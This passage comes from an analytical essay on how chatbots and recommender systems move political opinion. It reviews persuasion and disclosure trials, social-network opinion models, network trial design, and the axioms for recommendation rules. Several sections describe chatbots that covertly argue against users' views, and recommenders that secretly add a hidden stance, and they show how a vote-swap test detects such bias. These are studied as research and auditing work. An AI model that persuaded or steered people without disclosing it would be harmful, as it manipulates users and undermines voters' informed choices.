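Chatbots may also make people less decided. In *AI Weakens, But Does Not Strengthen, Political Attitudes*, researchers told a model either to strengthen or to weaken each participant's stated view. The model reduced participants' confidence in their views for up to 21 days, but there was no sign that it could increase that confidence. Rafael Batista suggested to NPR that chatbots might leave voters more confident in an existing lean. This experiment is some evidence against that, although Batista was describing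 users who ask the questions and a chatbot that selects what to tell them.

### Warnings and disclosure

Participants in the *Nature* study knew that the AI would try to persuade them (Nature Asia, 2025), but it still moved them. Two 2026 studies suggest that it would have moved them further if they had not known.

*A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion (2026)* warned some of its 3,208 participants that people can instruct language models to persuade, and that the information they give may be biased or selective. The warning made people less susceptible. The model argued against each person's initial view, but took a random side with anyone who began between 40 and 60 on the 100-point scale. People who give an extreme answer often give a milder one when asked again, even if nothing has persuaded them, so this drift can look like persuasion when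 a chatbot always argues against the initial view. Choosing a random side avoids this problem for people near the middle. For everyone else, the change from before to after is an unreliable measure of persuasion, though the comparison between warned and unwarned people is still reliable.

*Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots (2026)* showed people the chatbot's persuasive aim and its exact instructions. It tested 60 British policy positions, on most of which chatbots had already proved persuasive. Disclosure reduced persuasion on all 60, by an estimated 2 points or more on each, while a label had only a small effect.

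Whether the influence is covert therefore affects the size of the shift as well as its ethics. The opinion models can represent disclosure only as a smaller attention weight, and they can't predict how much smaller.

### Eight weeks of covert argument

A chatbot with a hidden agenda had very little effect in the only long field experiment of this kind, though the disclosure results might lead us to expect it to be especially effective. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) gave 3,160 people a chatbot to use for eight weeks. In one randomly chosen group, the chatbot covertly argued against each person's existing view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up naturally. A second group used an unmodified chatbot, and a third used the same unmodified chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation.

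The eight weeks of covert argument shifted attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, and the single open conversation by 0.36. On a yes-or-no question about the policy, these shifts equal 1 and 21 percentage points. The 21-point shift is close to the result of the search experiments, where a 39% rise would mean 19.5 points in an evenly split group, though the participants in this trial already had views.

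The two groups differed in how much argument they heard as well as in whether the chatbot hid its aim, so the comparison doesn't show that hiding the aim made the chatbot weaker. Economic policy probably rarely came up when people asked for recipes or help with a spreadsheet, whereas the open conversation was entirely about it. In the model, the covert chatbot would have a tiny attention weight on this topic, however much people used it for other things.

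Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger, because a chatbot can't force its users into a political debate. This seems right for most users on most days, but it is less reassuring for someone like Mia Taylor, who raised the subject with Claude herself, wanted an answer and had an election coming up. Her conversation was as focused as the open one, and a biased chatbot could also have tried to persuade her without disclosing it. None of these trials tested focused conversation and hidden persuasion together on undecided voters.

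Advice can also change what people do without changing what they believe. In *What Would Jeeves Do?*, Gorodnichenko and Heil (2026) ran a trial outside politics with about 4,000 Americans in July 2026. Participants learned the actual rate of past inflation, talked to an AI assistant for up to five minutes about what inflation meant for their household, did both, or did neither. The assistant generally recommended spending less. Its advice changed how people's expectations affected their planned and actual spending, but left their uncertainty and understanding of inflation largely unchanged. An opinion model fitted to these people's beliefs would miss much of the assistant's influence. Similarly, a chatbot's advice on strategic voting could change someone's vote without changing their views of the candidates.

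### A neutral voter guide

In *BallotBot*, Ash, Galletta and Opocher built a chatbot that answered questions using only California's official voter guide and wasn't meant to persuade anyone. In October 2024 they recruited 1,463 Californian voters and assigned each to one of three ballot measures, on the minimum wage, rent control or criminal penalties. Half of the voters could use the chatbot, and the other half had the guide itself.

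The chatbot helped people find information. On questions whose answers were deep in the guide, its users got 89% right, compared with 76% in the other group, and were about half as likely to be very sure of a wrong answer. A week later, without access to either source, the two groups scored the same.

Ash and colleagues found no clear effect on turnout or on how people voted. This is weak evidence that there was no effect, because only 913 people answered the final survey and each estimate uses fewer than 300 voters. Chatbot users were 1 percentage point more likely to vote yes on the minimum wage (95% interval about −10 to +12), 9 points more likely on rent control (−5 to +22) and 9 points more likely on criminal penalties (−3 to +21). Two of the three intervals include a shift as large as the one from an openly persuasive conversation.

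Both groups had the same official text, so the trial measures the chatbot's effect only relative to the guide. The researchers also didn't select undecided voters, though they asked everyone beforehand what they would need to know to decide confidently.

### Do undecided voters ask chatbots at all?

In a May 2026 poll of 1,892 registered voters, *Who's Asking AI About the 2026 Election?* found that only 9% of those undecided about their vote for Congress said they were likely to use a chatbot to learn about candidates, compared with 15% of those voting for Democrats and 17% of those voting for Republicans. The undecided were also less likely to use each of the other sources in the survey. They seem to be undecided partly because they don't follow politics, and the same lack of interest keeps them from talking about politics with chatbots.

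Low use greatly reduces the average effect. If 9% of undecided voters had a conversation that moved them by 10 points, all in the same direction, and nobody else heard about it, undecided voters as a whole would move by 0.9 points. Vargiu and Nai estimate that political advertising shifts vote choice by less than 1 percentage point, so the chatbots would have about as much effect as an ordinary campaign, which can still decide a close race.

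Tadepalli argues that if AI persuasion worked as well in the world as it does in studies, we should have seen evidence of it by now, because every campaign and intelligence agency can use it. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, also expects that it will be difficult to turn laboratory results into real influence. The lack of visible cases counts against very large effects, but it is much weaker evidence against effects of about a point, which would be hard to detect in an election result without a control group.

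AI also reaches these voters through search. In the same May poll, 62% of respondents planned to use Google Search to learn about candidates, and Google often places an AI-written summary above the results. A person who sees one hasn't chosen to discuss politics with an AI. The summaries work more like the answer boxes in the mock-election experiments, except that their readers also hear from friends, parties and other news sources. To estimate the summaries' effect, a researcher would need to know how much weight these readers give them, one of the quantities that trials like these can only partly identify.

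## Can the model's quantities be measured on a real platform?

The absorption probability h, the chance that a random walk from a user ends at the recommender, depends on every arrow the walk might follow. To calculate it for real users, a researcher would need to know who influences whom and how strongly, who is undecided, and how people update their opinions. To calculate a shift, they would also need to know the recommender's stance. A randomised trial can avoid some of these requirements by measuring the recommender's effect directly, but the result depends on how many of each user's friends are also in the trial.

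### Who influences whom

Chavalarias, Bouchaud and Panahi (2023) argue in *Can Few Lines of Code Change Society?* that a social graph built from platforms' records of who follows whom would mislead a modeller, because the recommender may never show users some of the accounts they follow. By their figure, Twitter users follow more than 700 accounts on average. For their own model, calibrated on French political tweets from autumn 2021, they built the network from retweets and quotes instead.

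A retweet is good evidence that someone saw a post, but not that the post changed their mind. People tend to share what they already agree with, so the strongest links in a retweet network may join people who would have agreed anyway.

The general problem is that people tend to form ties with others like themselves, which sociologists call homophily, and similar people often behave alike without influencing each other. *Homophily and Contagion Are Generically Confounded in Observational Social Network Studies* (Shalizi and Thomas, 2010) illustrates this with two friends, Ian and Joey, who both jump off a bridge. Joey's example may have inspired Ian. Or they may have become friends through a shared love of roller coasters, and the thrill-seeking behind it also led each of them to jump. Restraining Joey would help keep Ian from jumping only in the first case.

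Shalizi and Thomas prove that observation alone can't separate the two explanations if the shared trait is hidden. Suppose Ana and Ben became friends because they both worry about rent, and the researcher has no data on this. Ana's opinion in September is a clue to how much she worries and, because friends tend to be alike, to how much Ben worries. His worry affects his opinion in October, so Ana's September opinion helps predict it even if he never listens to her. Controlling for Ben's own September opinion doesn't remove this connection, and neither does assuming that all the relationships are linear, as the averaging models do.

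Christakis and Fowler, who studied whether obesity spreads between friends, tried to get around this problem by looking at friendships that only one of the two people reported. If influence runs mainly towards the person who named the other as a friend, the statistical association should be stronger in that direction. Shalizi and Thomas simulated a network in which nobody influenced anybody, and still found this asymmetry. It can arise when the people named as friends differ systematically in a hidden trait from those who name them, and the trait's effect on behaviour varies with its level.

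Another method is to compare people who match on every recorded trait, except that only one has a friend who adopted something. Aral and colleagues used it to study the adoption of an online service, matching users of an instant messaging system on 46 characteristics. Shalizi and Thomas call the study sophisticated, but point out that the effect of any unrecorded trait would still be counted as influence.

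Friends also share surroundings, so their opinions can move together even if neither influences the other. *Challenges to estimating contagion effects from observational data* (2017) calls this environmental confounding. A recommender could cause it too, by showing Ana and Ben the same posts because they have similar interests. A researcher who can't see the feed could then attribute its effect to their friendship.

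These errors carry over into h. Suppose Ana and Ben each give a chatbot an attention weight of 0.2, and each gives the other a share q of the remaining 0.8, with the rest going to their voters. Then

h = 0.2/(1 − 0.8q).

If q is 0.25 but homophily leads the researcher to estimate it at 0.75, the researcher will calculate h as 0.5, twice its true value of 0.25.

In *Challenges to estimating contagion effects from observational data*, Shalizi and Thomas show that influence becomes identifiable if the researcher records enough about people to account for everything that affects both their ties and their behaviour. They consider existing network data very unlikely to be that rich, and collecting better data would be expensive. A cheaper check, which they credit to Elwert and Christakis, uses a third person who is as similar to Ben as Ana is but has no influence on him. Any association between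 that person's opinion and Ben's must come from similarity. If Ana's opinion is more strongly associated with Ben's, the excess is presumably due to influence.

Experiments are more reliable. If a researcher randomly chooses Ana to receive a chatbot and Ben's opinion then changes, their similarity can't be the reason. In the Ana and Ben network, giving only Ana a chatbot with a stance of +1 moves her by 0.167 and Ben by 0.083. The ratio of Ben's shift to Ana's is one half, the weight Ben gives Ana. In a larger network, the ratio would also include Ana's influence on Ben through other people.

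### Who is undecided, and what the recommender promotes

Platform data show what people post, so they reveal little about people who post nothing. A silent user may be undecided, or may have a firm opinion and keep it private. Mistaking a firm user for an undecided one also changes the results for that user's friends. If Ben is really a quiet − voter, his h is 0 instead of 1/3, and Ana's falls from 1/3 to 0.2 because she no longer hears the chatbot through him. Chavalarias and colleagues exclude people with no political position from their model and study the most active accounts. This makes opinions easier to estimate but leaves out many of the users who matter most here.

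A survey can identify undecided users if it asks about the particular question before the recommender has had any effect. It could also ask how firmly they hold any initial lean, a quantity used in the Friedkin-Johnsen model.

The recommender's stance is easier to observe. Auditors can ask a chatbot the same question many times. For feeds, Gauthier and colleagues offered participants a browser extension that recorded the first 100 posts they saw under both the algorithmic and the chronological setting. 784 people ran it before the trial and 599 afterwards.

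Someone still has to turn those posts into a number between −1 and +1. Davidson and Ye treat stances as abstract quantities, which avoids the problem in a simulation but not on a real feed. If 60% of the relevant posts in a feed support + and 40% support −, the simplest estimate of the feed's stance is 0.2. This estimate treats every post as equally forceful and wrongly assumes that users read them all.

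### How people update

Even with the right graph, h would be wrong if people didn't average opinions. The usual alternative in economics is Bayesian learning, in which people treat what others say as evidence and work out how much of it is new. The two models can give very different results for a recommender. In the averaging model, Ana's h exceeds her attention weight because the chatbot's stance also reaches her through Ben. If Ana were a Bayesian who knew that Ben was repeating the same chatbot, she would not count his repetition as new evidence.

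Chandrasekhar, Larreguy and Xandri (2020), in *Testing Models of Social Learning on Networks*, tested which description fits better. They ran the same game with 665 villagers in Karnataka, India, in 2011 and 350 university students in Mexico City in 2017. Participants played in groups of seven. The experimenters showed each group two bags, one with five yellow balls and two blue, the other with five blue and two yellow, and chose one at random. Each player received a private signal that identified the chosen bag correctly with probability 5/7. Players then guessed which bag had been chosen, saw the guesses of their contacts in a network, and guessed again, for six rounds on average. They knew the whole network and could win money for a correct guess.

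The experimenters designed the networks so that Bayesians and people who follow the majority would behave differently. Some players had a contact who saw nothing they couldn't see themselves. A Bayesian would ignore any change in that contact's guess after the first round. Some players also belonged to a clan, a set of people who each have more links inside the set than outside it. Once everyone in a clan agrees, members who follow the majority never change their minds, even if they are wrong.

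| Behaviour | Villagers | Students |
|---|---|---|
| Clan stayed with a wrong guess when Bayesians would have changed | 94.6% | 30.3% |
| Player responded to a contact who had no new information | 93.1% | 61.4% |
| Player failed to copy a better-informed contact | 82.9% | 54.5% |
| Estimated share of Bayesian learners | 10% | 50% |

The second row is the most relevant to recommenders because it suggests that people count repeated information more than once. The estimated shares of Bayesians are imprecise, with standard errors of 13 percentage points for the villagers and 18 for the students. The 40-point difference between the groups has a standard error of about 23 points, so it could be due to chance, although the groups clearly differed in how often clans got stuck. *A Comment on "Testing Models of Social Learning on Networks"* (Agranov, Gillen and Persitz, 2024) later corrected the theory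 behind the third row. It showed that copying a better-informed contact is the best choice less often than the original paper stated. The correction affects one position in one of the three networks and leaves the published estimates unchanged.

The result supports the random walk less than it may appear to. Players could only guess one bag or the other, so Chandrasekhar and colleagues tested a version of DeGroot's model in which people follow the majority of their contacts' last guesses. The random walk generally can't represent this majority rule. The game also had a right answer and anonymous players, whereas people choosing a mayor may trust some friends more than others and want different things.

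The Friedkin-Johnsen model has had a more direct test, because participants in the experiment gave graded opinions. *A Theory of the Evolution of Social Power* (Friedkin, Jia and Bullo, 2016) reports the experiment, and *On the Dynamics of Influence and Appraisal Networks* (Bullo, 2018) summarises it. Thirty groups of four people each discussed a sequence of 15 choices between a risky option with a high payoff and a safer one with a low payoff. For each choice, participants privately recorded how confident they would need to be, from 0 to 100, to take the risk. They discussed the choice face to face for 3 to 27 minutes and recorded a final opinion. They then divided 100 "influence units" among the group, themselves included, to show how much each person had influenced them.

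The researchers put the first opinions and the influence units into the model and compared its predictions with the 1,800 final opinions. When the prediction was one point higher, the final opinion was on average 0.897 points higher (standard error 0.018). A perfect model would give 1. When they added people's first opinions to the regression, the coefficient on the prediction rose to 1.157, and the coefficient on first opinions was −0.282 instead of the 0 a perfect model would give. The negative value suggests that people were less attached to their first opinions than the model assumed.

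This is good evidence that weighted averaging describes small discussions. However, participants reported their influence weights after each discussion, when they knew whose view had prevailed, so the test doesn't show that anyone could have predicted the outcome beforehand. The experimenters also pressed the groups to reach consensus, and when four people end up close together, many different averages of their initial opinions would predict the result fairly well.

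In a follow-up, *How truth wins in opinion dynamics along issue sequences* (2017), Friedkin and Bullo applied the model to questions with a correct answer. One question was the probability that at least one of two medical teams will cure a disease, given each team's chance of solving every problem in its way. They conclude that the model substantially clarifies how groups come to accept the truth. This makes averaging more plausible for factual questions, where we might have expected people to be more Bayesian.

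Disarò and Valcher (2024) point out that weighted averaging also assumes an opinion's pull on a person grows in proportion to its distance from that person's own opinion. In *Social Influence and the Collective Dynamics of Opinion Formation*, Moussaïd, Kämmer and colleagues (2013) studied how 59 people revised their answers to 15 factual questions after seeing another person's answer and that person's confidence in it. In a model they derived from the results, repeated interactions could make a group's opinions converge or split. DeGroot averaging generally leads to consensus when everyone influences one another, so a split is hard to reconcile with it.

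None of these experiments included a recommender. They measured how people respond to each other, and a person may respond quite differently to a chatbot's answer than to a friend's.

### What a trial identifies

A trial that randomly gives some people a recommender and withholds it from others measures the average shift without needing a graph. In the linear model, each person's shift is

shift = h(u − u₀),

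where u is the recommender's stance and u₀ is the stance that would leave that person where they were. If only one person uses the recommender, u₀ is simply the position they would have held without it. For Ana this is 1/3, and her h is 0.25 when Ben doesn't use the chatbot. A stance of +1 therefore moves her by 0.25 × 2/3, or 0.167.

An on/off trial measures only the product. A chatbot with an h of 0.5 and a milder stance of 2/3 would also move Ana by 0.167, but it could move her much further if its maker changed its stance to +1. A trial that finds no effect from switching off a feed doesn't show that the feed has little influence, because a feed that matches Ana's existing position wouldn't move her however much influence it had.

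Some participants in a trial don't use the feed they are assigned, which further reduces the measured effect when estimates compare people by assignment, as they do in the X trial. In that trial, 85% of participants reported staying on their assigned feed most or all of the time, and Gauthier and colleagues observed 89% compliance among those who ran the browser extension. If 85% complied in both groups, assignment changed the feed for about 71% of people, and a difference of 4.7 percentage points by assignment would correspond to about 6.6 points among those people.

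To separate h from the stance, a trial can randomise the stance itself. One group gets a recommender that promotes +1 and the other gets one that promotes −1. Everything that doesn't depend on the stance cancels when we subtract:

x(+1) − x(−1) = (h + c) − (−h + c) = 2h,

where c is the contribution of the human voters. So h is half the difference between the two groups. If Ana and Ben both have the chatbot, Ana's position is 0.619 with one stance and −0.048 with the other, and half the difference is 0.333, as it should be. The average of the two positions is 0.286, which is c. A third group with no recommender would give u₀ as well, and an on/off trial of the real recommender could then be used to estimate its stance.

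Costello and colleagues' conspiracy experiment had this design. The closest example on a real feed is an independent study, cited by Gauthier and colleagues, that used a browser extension to move posts expressing anti-democratic attitudes and partisan animosity up or down in X's algorithmic feed. This affected how people felt about the two parties. The study didn't vary the feed's stance on an issue, but the same method could promote + posts to one group and − posts to another without the platform's cooperation.

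The calculation has three requirements. First, the stances must really be +1 and −1. If a chatbot is instructed to take those stances but its answers amount only to +0.5 and −0.5, half the difference will equal h/2.

When a survey is taken also matters, because h describes where opinions settle. If Ana and Ben start using the chatbot at the same time and update in rounds, half the difference between the groups is 0.2 after the first round, 0.28 after the second and 0.312 after the third. A survey taken straight after a conversation therefore measures something closer to the attention weight w than to h.

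Third, the linear model must be right. Under the confirmation-bias model of Grünter and colleagues, a chatbot that promotes +1 to both users leaves Ana at 0.324, and one that promotes −1 leaves her at 0.270. Half the difference is only 0.027, so the chatbot would appear to have almost no influence in the trial. But a chatbot that promotes +0.5 would bring her to 0.406, closer to +1 than the full-strength message does. Adding a group with a neutral chatbot wouldn't expose the problem, because Ana would end at 0.286, close to the midpoint of 0.297 that the linear model predicts. Adding a group with a half-strength message would expose it, because in the linear model such a message can never move Ana further than a full-strength one.

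### When friends are in different groups

Standard trials assume that one person's treatment doesn't affect anyone else's outcome. Statisticians call a violation of this assumption "interference", and it is almost unavoidable in a social network. The table shows how far Ana and Ben move from the positions they would hold without a chatbot, with u = +1 and w = 0.2.

| Who has the chatbot | Ana's shift | Ben's shift |
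|---|---|---|
| Ana only | 0.167 | 0.083 |
| Ben only | 0.167 | 0.333 |
| Both | 0.286 | 0.381 |

In a hypothetical trial with many pairs like Ana and Ben, a coin toss decides which of the two gets the chatbot. The treated users move by 0.25 on average, and the untreated users move by 0.125 because they hear about the chatbot's advice from their friends. A researcher who compares the two groups will report an effect of 0.125. Giving the chatbot to everyone would move them by 0.333 on average, so the researcher's estimate is only three-eighths of the full effect.

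This comparison has two errors. Untreated users' opinions have moved, so the comparison group is a poor substitute for a world without the chatbot. Treated users' opinions have moved less than they would in a full rollout, because their friends don't have the chatbot and hold them back. If a separate coin toss decided whether each person got the chatbot, some pairs would have two chatbots and some would have none. Both errors would then be smaller, and the reported effect would be 0.229.

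Recruiting strangers removes the first error but not the second. Gauthier and colleagues recruited through YouGov's national panel, so few participants are likely to have been friends. In the example, a trial with one participant from each pair would find an effect of 0.25 if nobody else used the chatbot. If everyone else already used it, the trial would find about 0.208, because the participant's friend would pass on the chatbot's stance whether or not the participant used it. The second situation is closer to X, where most participants already used the algorithmic feed. A trial there can accurately estimate the effect of one person changing feed, but changing everyone's feed could have a larger effect on the public.

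The usual remedy is cluster randomisation. The researcher divides the network into groups with many links inside them and few between them, then assigns whole groups to have the recommender or not. If each pair like Ana and Ben is a cluster, the treated pairs move by 0.333 on average and the untreated pairs don't move, so comparing them gives the full effect.

Real social networks don't divide so neatly into separate clusters. If a fifth of the weight Ana and Ben give to undecided friends goes to similar people in the other arm of the trial, the cluster estimate falls from 0.333 to 0.25. Larger clusters have fewer links crossing their boundaries, but they leave fewer units to compare. If 1,000 people are in clusters of 50, and outcomes within a cluster have a correlation of 0.1, the trial is about as precise as one with 170 unrelated people. Detecting an effect of a few percentage points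 would take a very large number of participants, which a platform can arrange much more easily than outside researchers can.

In a trial with 61 million Facebook users during the 2010 US congressional elections, Robert Bond and colleagues measured how much of an effect can pass between friends. Most users saw a message encouraging them to vote, with pictures of friends who had clicked a button to say they had voted. Small randomly chosen groups saw the message without the pictures or no message at all. The researchers estimated that the message with pictures produced about 60,000 extra votes directly and another 280,000 through close friends of the people who saw it. Comparing individual users who saw the message with those who didn't would have missed most of these votes.

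The trial measured turnout, so it doesn't show that opinions about candidates spread as easily. The message also encouraged people to announce that they had voted, which probably increased the spillover. A private conversation with a chatbot would reach a user's friends only if the user mentioned it or it affected what the user said to them.

Cluster randomisation also can't stop spillover through the recommender. If a chatbot learns from its users, as in the model of Acemoglu and colleagues, it can train on treated users' opinions and pass them on to untreated users in other clusters. To prevent this, the platform would have to run a separate copy of the chatbot for each arm of the trial and train each copy only on that arm's users.

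## Which axioms leave a recommender no choice about what to tell an individual?

Trials and fitted models estimate how far a recommender has moved people, while axioms could limit in advance what it may tell them. In this section, treating the axioms of Andersen and colleagues as protections against steering is again an inference.

### Five axioms that can't all hold

Symmetry has two parts, anonymity and neutrality. Anonymity means that if two people exchange places in the network, taking over each other's arrows and votes, the advice given at each place stays the same. Neutrality is the requirement mentioned earlier, that swapping all the + and − votes flips every + or − recommendation and leaves every 0 unchanged.

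Suppose Ana relies on one + voter, one − voter and nobody else. Swapping the votes has the same effect as exchanging the two voters' names. Anonymity requires Ana's advice to stay the same, and neutrality requires it to flip, so it has to be 0, which is why the rule needs a third answer besides + and −.

Anonymity would stop a recommender from giving a sponsor's vote extra weight, and neutrality would stop it from favouring one side. Even with both axioms, someone whom many people rely on still has more influence, because that influence comes from the arrows.

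Positive response requires that if Ana's recommendation is 0 or + and she gains an arrow to a new + voter, her recommendation must be +. With one + contact and one − contact she gets 0, so adding a second + contact must change her recommendation to +. The axiom would stop a recommender from withholding a recommendation whenever the evidence favoured a side it was biased against. But it also rules out a chatbot that never recommends a candidate to anyone, which hardly steers users towards a side, so the axiom seems to be more about making recommendations useful than about protecting users from manipulation.

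Under independence of irrelevant stuff (IIS), the advice Ana gets depends only on people she can reach by following arrows, and arrows leaving voters have no effect. If a thousand strangers vote − and no chain of arrows leads from Ana to any of them, deleting them doesn't change her advice. A recommender that satisfied IIS couldn't sway Ana by counting strangers' votes, whether they came from a trending list or from purchased accounts. It also couldn't give a friend's + vote less weight because that friend follows people who vote −.

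Some well-known methods fail IIS, including personalised PageRank, which adapts Google's method of ranking web pages to one user's point of view. A random walk starts at Ana, returns to her with a fixed probability at each step, and carries on past voters instead of stopping. The rule compares how often the walk visits + voters and − voters. In an earlier draft of their paper, Andersen and colleagues describe a case where Ana points to one − voter and one + voter, and the + voter points to a second + voter. Under IIS that last arrow is irrelevant, so Ana should get 0. With a return probability of 0.2, the walk makes on average 0.72 visits to + voters and 0.4 to the − voter between returns to Ana, so she gets +.

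The neighbourhood consensus axiom covers undecided people whose contacts all agree. If Ben relies only on + voters, and those voters have no links to anyone else, relabelling Ben as a + voter does not change anybody else's recommendation. The axiom would prevent a recommender from discounting an opinion because it arrives second-hand.

Personalised PageRank fails here too. In another case from the draft, Ana points to a + voter and to the first person in each of two chains of undecided people, both ending in a − voter. Relabelling the undecided people as − voters one at a time, from the far end of each chain, leaves Ana with two − contacts and one +, so she should get −. But PageRank discounts distant votes, and with the same return probability of 0.2 its advice becomes + once the − voters are five steps away.

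Transitivity compares different sets of voters on the same arrows. Ana "trusts A more than B" if she gets + when everyone in group A votes +, everyone in group B votes − and nobody else votes. Transitivity requires that if she trusts A more than B, and B more than C, then she trusts A more than C. Without it, a recommender might rank Ana's family above her colleagues on one question, her colleagues above her neighbours on another, and her neighbours above her family on a third, choosing each ranking to suit its aims.

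Andersen and colleagues prove that no rule satisfies all five axioms. In a version of their example, Ana points to four people in group A, three in group B and two in group C. Each member of B also points to one further member of C, who has no other links.

- When A votes + and B votes −, IIS lets us ignore the arrows leaving B. Ana has four + contacts and three −. Three of each would give 0 by symmetry, and positive response makes the fourth decisive, so Ana gets +. She trusts A more than B.
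- When B votes + and C votes −, we can again ignore the arrows leaving B. Ana has three + contacts and two −, so she trusts B more than C.
- When A votes + and C votes −, the members of B are undecided and each relies only on a − voter. Neighbourhood consensus turns all three into − voters. Ana now has four + contacts and five −, so she gets − and does not trust A more than C.

The loop arises because the members of B count for themselves when they vote and pass on C's opinion when they don't. A smaller network produces a similar loop under the random-walk rule. Ana points to three friends, the first friend points to the second, the second to the third, and the third to the first. If the first votes + and the second votes −, the undecided third friend passes on the first friend's + and Ana gets +, so she trusts the first more than the second. By the same reasoning, she trusts the second more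 than the third, and the third more than the first.

The proof that any four of the five are compatible gives a rule for each case:

| Axiom given up | A rule that satisfies the other four |
|---|---|
| Symmetry | Always advise + |
| Positive response | Always advise 0 |
| IIS | Count votes across the whole network, treating some people with unanimous contacts as voters |
| Neighbourhood consensus | Count only the user's direct contacts |
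| Transitivity | The random-walk rule |

The first row is the most troubling for undecided users. A recommender that tells everyone to choose +, whatever their friends think, satisfies four of the five axioms. It also satisfies half of the fifth, because it treats all names alike, and fails only the other half, neutrality.

### Replacing transitivity

Andersen and colleagues drop transitivity and add two axioms about how trust passes along arrows.

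Trust propagation lets us remove an intermediary without changing anyone's recommendation. Suppose Ana has two arrows to an undecided friend, who has one arrow to a + voter and one to a − voter. We can replace Ana's two arrows with one to each voter. In general, the number of arrows from Ana to the friend must equal the number leaving the friend, so that the friend's share of her trust stays the same. A recommender that obeys this axiom can't change its advice based on whether an opinion came directly or through a friend.

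The formal statement needs a small correction when the friend also relies on Ana, because it doesn't count the friend's arrows back to her. In the original Ana and Ben network, that would let us replace Ana's arrow to Ben with one to his − voter, leaving her at 0 although the random walk puts her at 1/3. The random-walk rule satisfies the axiom if we count all of Ben's arrows, as the proof does, and drop any that would lead from Ana to herself.

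Scale invariance means that multiplying all of a person's outgoing arrows by the same number changes no one's advice. For example, if Ben lists each of his contacts ten times instead of once, his advice and everyone else's stay the same. Lev and Tennenholtz describe an odd rule that breaks this axiom by giving an arrow extra weight when the person it points to has many outgoing arrows. Ana's most active friends would count for more just because they were active. A platform that earns money from activity might like such a rule.

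### Why only the random-walk rule is left

The random-walk rule is the only one that satisfies symmetry, positive response, IIS, neighbourhood consensus, trust propagation and scale invariance. The proof of this uniqueness theorem simplifies the network, using only changes that the axioms allow, until the right advice is obvious.

It starts by removing arrows to undecided people. Suppose Ben is undecided and has k outgoing arrows, and Ana has m arrows to him. Scale invariance lets us multiply Ana's arrows by k and Ben's by m, so there are now km arrows from Ana to Ben and km leaving Ben. Trust propagation then lets us replace Ana's arrows to Ben with arrows to his contacts. Repeating this for everyone leaves only arrows to voters and to undecided people who have no arrows of their own.

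Ana may now have several arrows to the same voter. Positive response covers only new voters, each with one arrow, so the proof has to split the repeated arrows. Applying neighbourhood consensus in reverse turns a + voter with k incoming arrows into an undecided person with k new + contacts. Trust propagation then connects Ana directly to those k voters.

The table shows the steps for Ana in the original network.

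| Step | Ana's arrows | Axiom used |
|---|---|---|
| Start | one to her + voter, one to Ben | – |
| Double her arrows | two to her + voter, two to Ben | scale invariance |
| Replace the arrows to Ben | two to her + voter, one to his − voter | trust propagation |
| Split the + voter in two | one to each of two + voters, one to the − voter | neighbourhood consensus, trust propagation |

In the third row, Ben's two arrows led to his − voter and back to Ana, and we dropped the one back to Ana. Ana can no longer reach Ben, so IIS lets us ignore him. If she had one + voter and one − voter, symmetry would give her 0. Her second + voter changes the result to + by positive response. Two of her three final arrows lead to + voters, which matches the 2/3 chance that her random walk reaches her + voter first. The same steps give Ben −.

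These changes don't affect the random-walk rule's advice either. A walk that returns to Ana starts again, and replacing an intermediary only combines two steps of the walk into one. The random-walk rule and any other rule that satisfies the axioms therefore agree on the simplified network, so they also agree on the original.

A recommender whose advice differs from the random-walk rule's on even one network therefore breaks at least one of the six axioms. The theorem doesn't show which, so we have to compare the recommender's advice on two or more related networks to find out.

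### The vote-swap test

Suppose a recommender presents itself as neutral but secretly adds a + stance with an attention weight of 0.2. As calculated earlier, Ana and Ben then have positions of 0.619 and 0.048, so it advises + to both. If the votes are swapped, so that Ana's contact votes − and Ben's votes +, Ana's position becomes 0.048 and Ben's becomes 0.619. The recommender again advises + to both, although neutrality requires both recommendations to flip.

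In this network, we could have shown that the recommender breaks the symmetry axiom without swapping the votes. Ana and Ben are mirror images of each other, so swapping the votes has the same effect as exchanging Ana and her voters with Ben and his. Symmetry therefore requires that they get opposite advice or that both get 0, so advising + to both breaks the axiom.

The swap is more useful on networks that aren't mirror images. The tester only has to change the votes the recommender receives and see what it recommends, and doesn't need access to its code or a view on what the right advice is.

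The test can miss a weaker bias. With a weight of 0.1 instead of 0.2, the hidden stance puts Ana at 0.492 and Ben at −0.129. After the swap they are at −0.129 and 0.492, so both recommendations flip as they should. The test works better on a network where the opinions balance exactly. If Ana relies on one + voter and one − voter, a hidden + stance of any weight makes her recommendation + both before and after the swap.

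If the recommender reports positions as well as signs, the test can also measure the bias. Ana's position in the linear model is hu + c, and swapping the votes changes c to −c, so the average of the two positions is hu, the recommender's contribution. For the hidden stance with a weight of 0.2, that average is (0.619 + 0.048)/2, or 1/3. Swapping the votes isolates hu because the stance stays fixed, whereas randomising the stance with the voters fixed, as in the trials discussed earlier, isolates h.

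Passing the test doesn't show that a recommender follows the random-walk rule. Suppose Ana relies equally on her + voter and Ben, and Ben now relies only on his − voter. The random-walk rule gives Ana a score of 0. A recommender that secretly adds a neutral stance with a weight of 0.2 to each person's average gives Ben −0.8 and Ana 0.08, so it advises + to Ana. If the + and − votes are swapped, it advises −, so it satisfies neutrality. But it breaks neighbourhood consensus, under which Ben should count as a full − voter. It gives Ana's direct contacts more weight than the people they rely on.

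Real AI systems also give different answers to the same question, so a single failure proves little. *AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues, 2026) treats an AI system as a black box that turns people's stated preferences into an outcome, and proposes counting how often the system violates an axiom over a set of test inputs. The paper doesn't apply this to neutrality, but a tester could run the swap on many networks and report the share of recommendations that fail to flip. Bachmann and colleagues caution that such measures depend heavily on which test cases are used.

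They also point out that a system can satisfy anonymity by ignoring everyone equally. A chatbot that always answered 0 would satisfy it, because swapping votes would never change the answer. The positive response axiom rules out such a chatbot.

### Majority rules

Other axioms can determine the recommendation, but only on some kinds of network. The majority axiom requires a person's recommendation to match the strict majority of the votes and recommendations of the people they point to, or to be 0 if there is no such majority. On a network without loops, only the majority-of-majorities rule satisfies this axiom.

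With loops, the axiom can leave the recommender a choice. Suppose three undecided friends each point to the other two and to one − voter. If all three get −, each matches the majority of their contacts. The same is true if all three get +, because two of each friend's three contacts are then +. A recommender could therefore advise + to the whole group and satisfy the axiom, even though every opinion from outside the group is −.

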